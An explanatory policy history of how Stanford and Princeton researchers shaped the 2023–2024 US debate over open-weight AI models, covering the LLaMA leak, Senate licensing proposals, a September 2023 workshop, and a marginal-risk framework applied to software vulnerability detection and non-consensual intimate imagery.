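# How Stanford and Princeton researchers influenced US policy on open-weight AI models, 2023 to 2024

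## What was the dispute over open model weights in 2023?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) worked together on whether the US government should restrict AI models that anyone can download. They held a workshop, published papers and wrote to the Commerce Department, which reported to the president on the same question in July 2024. The dispute they joined had intensified in March 2023, when someone posted a Meta language model on a public internet forum.

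### Weights and what their release changes

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions or writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 are examples. In 2023 the most capable ones cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Training produces the model's weights, which are numbers that determine its output for a given input. The largest version of Meta's first LLaMA model had 65 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run and alter the model.

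OpenAI and most other leading developers kept their weights private. Customers used the models through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's machines. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented this partly as a safety measure, because OpenAI ran the models itself and could watch for misuse and act on it. He acknowledged that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with its partner Microsoft partly to protect intellectual property.

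An open foundation model, or open-weight model, is one whose weights are widely available, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) describe what changes once the weights are public. More people can get the model, even if the licence limits who may use it, because developers can hardly enforce such terms. Users can customise it much more freely. One common method is fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, which can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Users can also run the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to an outside company. The developer can stop offering the weights but cannot recall existing copies, which their owners can pass on. By default, it also cannot see what anyone does with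 the model.

Most of these differences are matters of degree, although publishing a model's weights is irreversible. For example, Kapoor and colleagues noted that some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models, which can also weaken safeguards, and that companies that host open models for others could help a developer with some monitoring.

### The case for openness and the case against

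In September 2023, on the day of their workshop, four of the Stanford and Princeton researchers, including Kapoor and Bommasani, described both fears in *Is the future of AI open or closed?* They wrote that a closed path could concentrate power to a degree unprecedented under capitalism, while open models might be easier for bad actors to misuse.

The worry about power was that the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do for everyone who depends on it. With open weights, a company or public body that uses the model can set different limits, and new firms can build products without asking a competitor for access. Scientists also had reasons to want open weights, because some kinds of safety research require them and nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. But Kapoor and colleagues conceded that these benefits have limits, since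 published weights don't show where the training data came from, and open developers generally lack the user feedback logs that closed developers use to improve their models.

Critics of open release warned that people could use the models to spread disinformation, run scams, make sexual images of real people without their consent, or get help building biological weapons. A closed developer can, at least in theory, cut off a user who attempts any of these, but an open developer has no way to do so, and users can remove an open model's safeguards.

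Both sides could be right about all of this and still disagree about policy, because people also misuse closed models and a lot of dangerous information is already on the web. The Stanford and Princeton researchers came to frame the dispute around marginal risk, the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology such as web search.

### LLaMA, the Senate and the calls for licensing

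Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, a copy appeared on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a format for sharing large files directly between users, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Five days later, Guzman (2023) reported in Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that advocates of open research expected the leak to push developers to build safeguards. Most large companies still kept their models closed, but Meta said it would continue with open research.

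Congress was by then looking for a way to regulate AI. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon proposed much the same, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, which judged licensing insufficient on its own. On 10 June, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), at Princeton, objected more strongly in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They compared licensing to nuclear non-proliferation and argued that it would benefit only the companies already in the lead.

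On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. In their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they acknowledged that open access lets more people find and fix a model's faults, and that centralised AI could entrench the big technology firms. But they thought that, at this stage of the technology, a company that runs a model centrally can respond to abuse better than one that has given it away.

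The senators' evidence varied in strength. After Stability AI openly released the image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make pornographic deepfakes of real people, a real harm that the company had no way to undo. The senators also reported that when asked to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. This is good evidence that Meta had released LLaMA with few safeguards, but weaker evidence that open weights increase fraud, because a swindler can write such a note unaided. The senators themselves also listed malware, phishing and financial fraud that people had produced with ChatGPT, a closed model.

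Blumenthal and Hawley gave Zuckerberg until 15 June to say what risk assessment Meta had made before the release, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to publish. Experts interviewed for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. But later in June, VentureBeat reported in *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* that Meta was preparing to let businesses use the model, and by September the company had released the weights of its successor, Llama 2.

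On 8 September the two senators announced a framework for legislation, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). The framework would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would have had to test its models before deployment, manage their risks and report harmful incidents. The senators also wanted companies to be liable in court for harms their models cause, and proposed export controls to limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries.

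The framework does not mention open models, but an open developer would have had trouble complying with it. A company can report only the incidents it learns of, and export controls on a model have little effect once anyone in China can download it. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy nevertheless endorsed licences for models like GPT-4 that October, in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). Two years later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pursuing the idea. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill that would make developers of the largest models pay $1 million for every day they deployed one without going through a federal evaluation.

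### The researchers and their first joint filing

CRFM is part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In 2023 its director was Percy Liang, a computer scientist, and Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral candidate, led its work on society. At Princeton, Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science, was about to become director of CITP, where Sayash Kapoor was a researcher and doctoral candidate. Kevin Klyman, also at Stanford, wrote the *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* and was an author of the 2024 paper on societal impact. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, studied whether popular proposals for regulating AI could work. In a law review article, Ho and co-authors (2024) assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and cautioned against a rush to heavy regulation.

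The two centres first addressed the government together on 12 June 2023, six days after the senators' letter. They were responding to a request for comment from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. A request for comment is a list of questions that a federal agency publishes and anyone may answer in writing by a deadline. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) dealt mainly with how audits, assessments and similar checks could give the public reason to trust AI systems.

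Bommasani, Kapoor, Narayanan and Liang signed the Stanford CRFM and Princeton CITP comment (2023) with Daniel Zhang, who managed policy initiatives at HAI. They argued that the public knew too little about foundation models for anyone to hold developers to account, and that the secrecy was getting worse. They asked the government to track the AI supply chain, recording which data and computing power go into which models, and which products depend on them. Regulators could then see how many services a fault in one model would affect, much as the car safety agency can order a recall when it finds a bad batch of brakes. The five also asked for public evaluations of all foundation models, and wanted the government to require every developer, including closed ones, to give outside researchers access.

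Their third request concerned open models directly, and it had four parts:

- The government should require developers to evaluate open models, and to do so transparently, before releasing them.
- Regulators should enforce existing consumer protection and product safety rules against companies that sell products built on open models.
- Policy should strengthen the places where misuse does its damage. For disinformation that means social media platforms, and for hacking it means vulnerable software.
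- Federal money should support research on the risks of open models and on ways to reduce them.

The first item would legally require open developers to test their models before release, but the researchers wanted most of the burden to fall on the companies that bring products to market. They wrote that these companies are better targets for such rules because open developers are often badly placed to control what others do with their models.

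The researchers argued for openness largely by analogy with open-source software such as Linux and Firefox, an analogy that holds better for innovation than for security. They had fresh evidence on innovation, because LLaMA had prompted a lot of research into smaller and cheaper models within months. They cited Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and presented on CRFM's own website. The senators had also cited Alpaca, but as a warning, because Stanford took it down soon after release over false and troubling answers. On security, the researchers argued that flaws in open models are easier to find and address. Flaws may well be easier to find, but they are harder to fix because the developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. The senators had made much the same point.

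The comment also defined its central term, "open-source", loosely. The Stanford CRFM and Princeton CITP signatories reserved the term for models with downloadable weights, no major restrictions on use, and training that other researchers could reproduce. LLaMA, their main example of what openness had achieved, did not fit this definition because Meta had offered it only to approved researchers. By 2024 the group had settled on a simpler test, whether the weights are widely available.

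### What weight an agency must give to comments

When a US agency issues a rule, meaning a binding regulation, it must consider the comments it received and respond to the significant ones, as Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. Courts commonly treat a comment as significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change to the rule. In 2024, the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to one line of criticism.

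NTIA promised only to draw on the comments, along with other public engagement, in drafting a report on AI accountability. It proposed no regulation, so the duty Levin describes does not apply. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends good procedure to agencies, has addressed requests for information that come before any proposed rule. Its *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) recommends, but does not require, that agencies review the responses and, if they later propose a rule, explain how the responses influenced it.

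NTIA was therefore free to quote the Stanford and Princeton researchers, use their ideas without credit, or pass over them. It received roughly 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It had the same freedom in 2024, when it asked the public about open weights for a report that a presidential executive order had called for. Because NTIA's staff chose which comments to cite, a citation is some evidence that they found a comment useful, while an omission is much weaker evidence that they ignored it.

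## What did the September 2023 workshop do?

On 21 September 2023, thirteen days after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their licensing framework, CITP and CRFM held an online Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models. Kapoor, Bommasani, Liang and Narayanan organised it, and anyone could watch the livestream. The six-and-a-half-hour programme had a keynote and three sessions, on principles, practices and policy (Princeton and Stanford, 2023). In each session, invited experts gave short talks, held a panel discussion and took audience questions.

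The organisers already thought developers should publish the weights of some models. In a blog post that day, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that open models "have a place in this mix" of release strategies, though openness need not mean a free-for-all. On the event page, they called a responsible open-source AI ecosystem "crucial and urgent". So they mainly asked the speakers how to release models responsibly, whereas the senators had asked Meta to explain why it had released one at all.

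### Meta and the other open developers

Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research and a professor at McGill University, gave the keynote. Meta was the only organisation with two speakers. Pineau's slot was by far the longest, at about 47 minutes, while most other speakers had 7 to 16 minutes for their opening remarks, according to the recording times in Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023).

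Pineau's main example was PyTorch, open-source software for building machine learning models. According to Klyman's recap, she described it as proof that sharing a technology with a larger and more diverse community speeds up progress, which she called her "core hypothesis". She also argued that developers hold themselves to a higher standard when outsiders can examine their work. PyTorch is good evidence that openness helps innovation, but much weaker evidence about misuse, because people who download it get a tool for building models, not a trained model.

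Pineau accepted that the scale of foundation models gives their developers greater obligations. She said that Meta begins every AI project intending to release all of its components, but sometimes can't because the research fails or other concerns arise. She also described the precautions Meta had taken with several models, including LLaMA, whose weights had leaked anyway.

Melanie Kambadur, a research engineering manager at Meta, described the release of Llama 2. Meta had invested heavily in red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, and had trained the model further on human examples and feedback. Kambadur said this made Llama 2 about as safe as the leading closed models. That may have been true of the model as released, but not necessarily after users fine-tuned it. She also asked other open developers to publish more safety tools, such as benchmarks and models that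 score the safety of other models' answers.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts models, made the strongest claim for openness. He argued that developers cannot build foundation models responsibly without it, because only openness gives outsiders meaningful transparency and a way to seek redress. Hugging Face also used licences that ban some uses of a model, although these bans are hard to enforce.

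Stella Biderman, the executive director of the research group EleutherAI, wanted "radical transparency, at least by some people", because researchers could not otherwise answer important policy questions. She did not think every developer had to be fully transparent, so her argument would hold even if some companies kept their most capable models closed.

### Security and the costs of release

William Isaac, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, came closest to arguing for restraint. He described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. As a developer moves towards openness, it gives up some control over how its model behaves, but the wider research community learns more from the model. Isaac told the audience that "it is not costless to release highly-capable systems out into the public". He was the only speaker from a leading developer of closed models, and in Klyman's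 account he did not say which models should stay closed.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had studied adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's safety filters. He argued that closed models are not guaranteed to be more secure than open ones, because they are vulnerable to these attacks too. He called some of the weaknesses "unpatchable bugs" and said that people should treat foundation models only as tools and keep humans involved in their use.

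Kolter's argument weakens one part of the case for closed models, the claim that the developer's safeguards will stop a determined user. It does not affect Altman's point to the Senate that a company running its own model can watch for misuse and act on it. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), the policy brief that followed in December, made both points.

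The other speakers on principles mostly thought openness improved security. Mitchell Baker, the chief executive of Mozilla, said open-source development can make software more secure, but nobody had settled who should be liable for harm even from closed software, which is a simpler case. Peter Henderson, who was about to become an assistant professor at Princeton, thought public bodies could use open models more easily because they can inspect them more thoroughly. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Humane Intelligence, had helped organise a public red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. She discussed risks such as fraud, some of which participants had tested there, and said the open-source community had often done a good job of policing risky practices itself.

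### The policy session

Stefano Maffulli led the Open Source Initiative, the organisation that decides which software licences count as open source. He compared the situation in 2023 to the early years of open-source software, when it was unclear which laws applied. He expected established companies to resist openness, as some had then, and credited open source with 25 years of innovation.

Peter Cihon, a policy manager at the code-sharing platform GitHub, thought this comparison had limits. He argued that foundation models are so capable that their developers have more responsibility than people who publish ordinary software. He proposed tiered duties for the EU's AI Act, which was then under negotiation. Every open developer would have to assess its model's risks and provide technical documentation, and developers of open models above a certain threshold would have to do more.

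Cihon's proposal would have placed legal duties on even the smallest open developers, even though he worked for a company that serves them. The EU's negotiators reached a deal that December. As Bommasani and colleagues understood it, the Act would exempt open models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of the total computation used. This was more lenient toward smaller models than Cihon's proposal.

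Cori Zarek, the deputy administrator of the US Digital Service, a federal unit that helps agencies improve their technology, spoke from the White House. She said that open-source software had become extremely common across federal agencies, and that the government influences it by issuing guidance and by buying software under procurement rules. She was the only serving federal official among the speakers, and in Klyman's account she took no position on model weights. Less than six weeks later, President Biden signed the executive order that called for NTIA's report on open weights. Her talk shows that the researchers could get an official to take part in their event, but it is not evidence that the event influenced the order.

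Ho, the last to give opening remarks, raised the question the researchers later built on. After summarising the proposals in Congress for registration and licensing, he asked whether regulation was necessary given the "marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual", meaning the risk the models add to what would exist without them. He then asked a "sharper version" of the question, whether open models need anything unique.

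These two questions can have different answers. If chatbots made fraud much easier than it was with web search alone, but open chatbots helped fraudsters no more than closed ones, there would be a reason to regulate foundation models in general but not to single out open ones. The December brief by Bommasani and colleagues includes both comparisons in its definition of marginal risk.

Ho also recommended adverse event reporting, already used in medicine, in which developers and users report failures and harms after a model is in use. He said regulators need such reporting to learn which new risks actually occur, and he wanted it used alongside audits and red teaming. As with the incident reports in the senators' framework, developers of open models could report little, so many reports would have to come from the businesses and individuals who run the models. In Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event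 Reporting for AI* (2025), Ho and two co-authors proposed collecting reports from both developers and downstream users. They argued that testing before release is not enough because the most serious risks often appear only after a model is in use.

In November 2023 NAIAC, a federal advisory body, also recommended adverse event reporting for AI, according to the list of recommendations in its *National AI Advisory Committee*. The timing alone does not show that Ho's talk prompted the recommendation.

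### Who was missing

Seven of the thirteen speakers worked for organisations that release or host open models or promote open-source software: Meta, Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, GitHub and the Open Source Initiative. No speaker represented the senators or the companies that had asked for licensing, and none was there to argue that developers should stop releasing the weights of their most capable models.

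Researchers and activists elsewhere were raising concerns about open release at the time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), published on 29 September, eight days after the workshop, examined the risks of open release and other ways to achieve its aims. Elizabeth Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and none of the paper's authors had spoken at the workshop. Holly Elmore organised a protest for the same day outside Meta's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop publishing weights, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The main argument in the online call to join, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, was that anyone can remove a model's safety measures once its weights are public.

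People who work with victims of AI-generated sexual images were also absent. The specific harms that speakers raise in Klyman's recap are fraud, self-harm and environmental damage, and the recap doesn't mention sexual images or biological weapons. But by December the organisers had concluded that the harm open models were doing was better documented for sexual images of children and non-consenting adults than for most of the other misuses they examined.

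Most of the workshop's participants were sympathetic to open weights, so their views don't show what AI experts in general thought, even if critics were invited and declined. The participants still disagreed about how far the comparison with open-source software holds and whether open developers need new legal duties. At least five of the speakers (Baker, Biderman, Jernite, Maffulli and Pineau) signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, as did Narayanan. The statement called openness "an antidote, not a poison" for AI safety.

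The organisers did not claim that the workshop represented a consensus of the field. In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues described widespread disagreement about open models, and they sought comments from people outside their group. Among those they thanked was Helen Toner, co-author of a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that they cited for the case against open release.

### From the workshop to the later papers

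The researchers traced their next two publications to the workshop. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post introducing the December brief, they said they had based the brief on lessons from the workshop and on their work since. The brief's ten authors included all four organisers but only one speaker, Ho. In the longer paper, released in February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the workshop was its "genesis". They also thanked the participants in a second workshop, at Stanford, so the September event was not their only source of advice.

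Eight of the thirteen speakers later co-wrote the February paper, which had 25 authors. Five of those eight also signed the joint comment to NTIA, which Stanford HAI (2024) published in March with 21 signatures.

| Speaker | Organisation in September 2023 | Author of the February 2024 paper | Signed the March 2024 comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau | Meta | Yes | No |
| Mitchell Baker | Mozilla | No | No |
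| William Isaac | Google DeepMind | No | No |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Peter Henderson | Princeton (incoming) | Yes | Yes |
| Yacine Jernite | Hugging Face | Yes | No |
| Stella Biderman | EleutherAI | Yes | Yes |
| Melanie Kambadur | Meta | No | No |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | No | No |
| Stefano Maffulli | Open Source Initiative | Yes | Yes |
| Peter Cihon | GitHub | Yes | No |
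| Cori Zarek | US Digital Service | No | No |
| Daniel Ho | Stanford | Yes | Yes |

The workshop gave the group a public occasion to work through the question a few months before NTIA asked for written answers. But the overlap does not prove that the workshop brought these people together or changed their minds. Ho and Henderson had already co-written a Stanford report on foundation models with Bommasani and Liang in 2021. The organisers may also have invited people whose views they knew and shared.

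Ho's question about marginal risk became central to the brief, the paper and the comment, but the researchers left out most of the speakers' proposals for new duties. They did not ask for adverse event reporting in either the brief or the comment, and they did not adopt Cihon's plan to make every open developer assess its model's risks. The closest they came to proposing a new duty in the comment was suggesting that policymakers consider disclosure requirements.

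The three speakers who helped write the paper but did not sign the comment all worked for companies: Pineau at Meta, Jernite at Hugging Face and Cihon at GitHub. Those who did sign said they were writing in a personal capacity.

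## How did the researchers propose to judge the risk of open models?

In the December brief, Bommasani and colleagues had called the marginal risk of open models the "critical question". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, released on 27 February 2024 by researchers from 16 organisations, set out a method for answering it. In a blog post the same day, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that people disagreed about openness because they made imprecise claims about its effects. NTIA had published more than 50 questions about open weights the week before, and the researchers expected its report to influence US policy.

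### Open models and their benefits

Kapoor and colleagues divided all foundation models into open and closed, a division they called "reductive, but useful". They counted a model as open if its weights were widely available. A model with an age limit on its users could therefore still be open, while one that customers could fine-tune only through an API was closed. This definition follows the wording of President Biden's executive order, so it covered the models NTIA was asking about, along with many smaller ones.

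The researchers traced both the benefits and the risks to five properties of open models: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor its use. One property can have both good and bad effects. For example, local use protects a hospital's records, but it also hides a scammer from the developer. The hospital and the scammer both still need the expertise to set up the model and enough computing power to run it.

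Kapoor and colleagues expected open weights to help innovation as well as give more people a say in what a model may do. Developers had adapted open models to Thai, for example. But developers of open models gain less from economies of scale because users customise the models in so many ways.

Open weights also make some research possible. One group of scientists wanted to simulate how people behave, including their toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Other research needs more than the weights. For instance, researchers have to see the training data to find out whether a model amplifies the biases in it.

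Outsiders can examine a model more closely if they have its weights, but they can't learn from the weights how much energy the developer used or how it treated the workers who labelled its data. Several of the same researchers compiled an index of developers' transparency in 2023. According to the joint comment that Stanford HAI published, open developers did better than closed ones on nine of the index's 13 main dimensions.

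The last benefit was less dependence on a few companies. If many products use the same model, one flaw can affect them all, as happened with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in widely used processors. Users can customise open models to behave differently from one another, which reduces this danger. Open weights also make it cheaper to compete. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 rental prices, an expense that a firm avoids by downloading the weights. But they did not expect open models to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. The signatories of the joint comment added that most developers build on the same few open models, which limits the variety.

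These limits matter because the definition requires only that the weights be published. That is enough to create all the risks that Kapoor and colleagues discussed, but some of the benefits for science and transparency depend on data and documentation that an "open" developer may keep secret. The researchers also acknowledged that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented, and asked competition regulators to measure it. They did not design a test for the benefits as they did for the risks.

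### The six steps

The researchers thought a study of biological weapons showed why such a test was needed. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported what a malicious user of an open language model could learn about making a pandemic virus. They concluded that preventing mass harm from highly capable AI would require preventing the spread of model weights. Kapoor and colleagues called the study a "cautionary tale" because it did not compare the model's information with what anyone could find on the internet.

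In January 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each published a study that made this comparison. Neither study found that participants with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than participants with only the internet. These results weakened the MIT researchers' case against open weights. They don't prove that the models gave no help, since a study can miss a small effect, and they apply only to the models of the time.

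Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling, a practice in computer security in which analysts work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst specifies the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that might be, because a lone hacker has different resources from a state.
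2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical, like spam filters, or legal, like the laws against distributing sexual images of children.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, by comparing what people can do with open models to what they could do anyway.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, by strengthening old defences or building new ones.
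6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Phishing, in which a swindler sends emails that seem to come from someone the victim trusts, shows why the order matters. An open model can write such emails quickly, but people already write them by hand, and email providers check the sender's network traffic as well as the text. If these checks catch AI-written phishing emails as often as handwritten ones, the marginal risk is small even though the model writes them well, and an analyst who looked only at the model's writing would miss this.

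In the fourth step, an analyst can compare an open release with the world as it is, or with a hypothetical one in which the developer offers the same model only through an API. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the API would be safe, because users can get around its safeguards too. In the fifth step, the analyst must consider how defences will change, including how defenders can use open models to detect disinformation or find software bugs.

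The signatories reduced the six steps to five in the joint comment, which Stanford HAI published a month later. They combined existing risk and existing defences under "background conditions" and renamed the ease of defence "resilience to marginal risk", but otherwise kept the content the same. NTIA used its own version of marginal risk in its July report.

Kapoor and colleagues listed several limits of the framework. It covers only known risks. It does not weigh the marginal risk of a release against its benefits, or count what society loses if a developer keeps a model closed, so even a complete assessment is not enough to decide whether to publish the weights. The framework also does not ensure that companies cooperate on a defence once an analyst has identified one. It covers only deliberate misuse, and the researchers explicitly set aside scenarios they called speculative, in which an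 AI system takes control.

### How seven earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to review earlier work on seven kinds of misuse, including child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. For each kind, they chose one study that discussed openness and judged whether it covered each step of the framework fully, partly or not at all.

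| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Full | Part | None | None | Part | None |
| Cyberattacks | Part | None | Part | None | Part | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Part | None | None | Part | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Part | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | Full |
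| NCII | Full | Part | None | Part | Part | None |
| CSAM | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

Most of the studies described the threat clearly but were weak on the comparison. Four contained no evidence of marginal risk by the reviewers' standard. The disinformation study, by Micah Musser, estimated how much money a propagandist could save by having a language model write posts. Kapoor and colleagues objected that a propagandist also has to maintain fake accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs far more than the writing. For biological weapons, they chose the MIT study. It lacked a comparison with the internet, and they noted that it also left out some notable defences, such as controls on buying raw materials and on the machines that make DNA.

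Only the CSAM study, which David Thiel and colleagues published in June 2023, covered every step. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums for sharing CSAM. Most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They explained that even a small total would cause harm, because offenders could make new images of children who had already been abused, and moderators and police would have to search through realistic fakes to find children in danger. They also explained where each possible defence fell short. For example, users had disabled the watermark that would have identified an image as AI-generated.

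The scores measure how complete a study was, not how large the risk is. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete assessment does not mean the study is flawed, only that it doesn't show by itself that open models increase the risk. For example, they judged the NCII study incomplete, partly because its author had not compared open models with closed ones or with Photoshop, but they found considerable marginal risk when they assessed NCII themselves.

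The review was also small. It used one study for each of seven kinds of misuse, too few to represent everything known about them, and some of the studies were odd choices. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, three years before the release of Stable Diffusion. The cyberattack study was the broad report by Seger and colleagues, and the reviewers scored only its material on cybersecurity. In the comment published by Stanford HAI, the signatories told NTIA that for six of the seven areas, the studies they had analysed gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk. That is accurate, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding about all the research in those areas.

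### Finding software flaws

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples and called both analyses preliminary. The first was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. They treated this separately from malware writing because the attackers, tools and defences differ, and complained that researchers often lump such threats together as "cybersecurity".

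Those who might misuse such tools range from individual hackers to states. They already have an advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. They also had good tools before foundation models existed. Fuzzers feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free package for testing a system's defences, can help automate the search for flaws.

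Defenders use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do, and many companies pay outsiders who report them. Defenders also build systems in layers, so an attacker who gets past one defence still faces the next.

The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws in software. Sellers on the dark web advertised AI tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools relied on open models. Closed models did not look much safer. Their developers can monitor what customers do, but a criminal looking for a flaw makes the same request as a programmer who wants to fix it. To illustrate, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of code with a recently discovered flaw, and both models found it. One example can't establish that the models were equally good, but it does show that the closed model could help a criminal too.

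Language models could also help defenders. Google had used them to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer and, in its malware detection service, to explain what suspicious files do. The researchers expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but this depended on the assumptions they stated in the last step, which were that defenders would keep better access to the most advanced tools and spend money on using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

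Their finding described early 2024, and AI-assisted attacks have since become common. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in them since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency blamed this largely on widely available hacking software that attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". But the resellers presumably offer closed models, so the NCSC's account doesn't show how much of the rise comes from open ones. One of the agency's technology chiefs expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, the opposite of what the researchers had assumed. The agency also said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

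### Sexual images of real people

The second example was digitally altered non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the perpetrators are usually individuals, or groups on platforms like Reddit and Telegram, who make images of public figures or people they know.

This harm also existed before foundation models, as people made such images with Photoshop and later with simple face-swapping programs. By 2020, a single bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Victims suffer psychologically, and some perpetrators use the images for extortion. The main defence was to remove the images from large platforms. A non-profit called Stop NCII helps platforms do this together.

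Both examples involve an old harm, existing tools and partial defences, but they differ in the fourth step. People had used open models to make vast numbers of these images over the previous two years, and the researchers could cite several incidents that harmed real people. A user can fine-tune an open model on pictures of one person and share the result, so that others can make images of that person without the skill that Photoshop required. The comparison with closed models also gave a different result. The developer of a closed image generator can block requests for sexual images much more easily than it can tell a criminal's request to find a bug from a programmer's. With an open model, users can remove the block.

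In the fifth step, the researchers thought it was generally not feasible to stop the models from spreading, because many could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. They considered it feasible, and justified, to crack down on versions tailored to make NCII and on the distribution of the images. Several legislatures were considering penalties, but perpetrators can share images anonymously or through encrypted messages, and it was unclear how well the laws would work. Under assumptions and uncertainties, the researchers wrote that people would keep misusing the models already released, even if developers found robust safeguards for future ones.

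The researchers concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and that these harms seemed hard to defend against. Later evidence supports their finding about risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the UK government coordinated, cited several studies showing that the open release of image generators had significantly increased the creation of both kinds of material.

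Even when they found considerable risk, the researchers did not recommend restricting weights. In the joint comment, which Stanford HAI published, the signatories argued that the best places to intervene might be downstream, after the model's release. That was hard to dispute for the image generators already in circulation, since nobody could withdraw them. The executive order would also have been a poor tool for restricting their successors, because its definition of a dual-use foundation model began at tens of billions of parameters, and an image generator that runs on a phone is far smaller.

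### When the evidence comes too late

The researchers wanted governments to have evidence of marginal risk before imposing heavy requirements on developers of open models. In the comment that Stanford HAI published, the signatories accepted that concern about misuse was warranted, but wrote that substantive requirements should rest on "substantial empirical evidence". They thought there was too little evidence on risks other than CSAM and NCII for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation.

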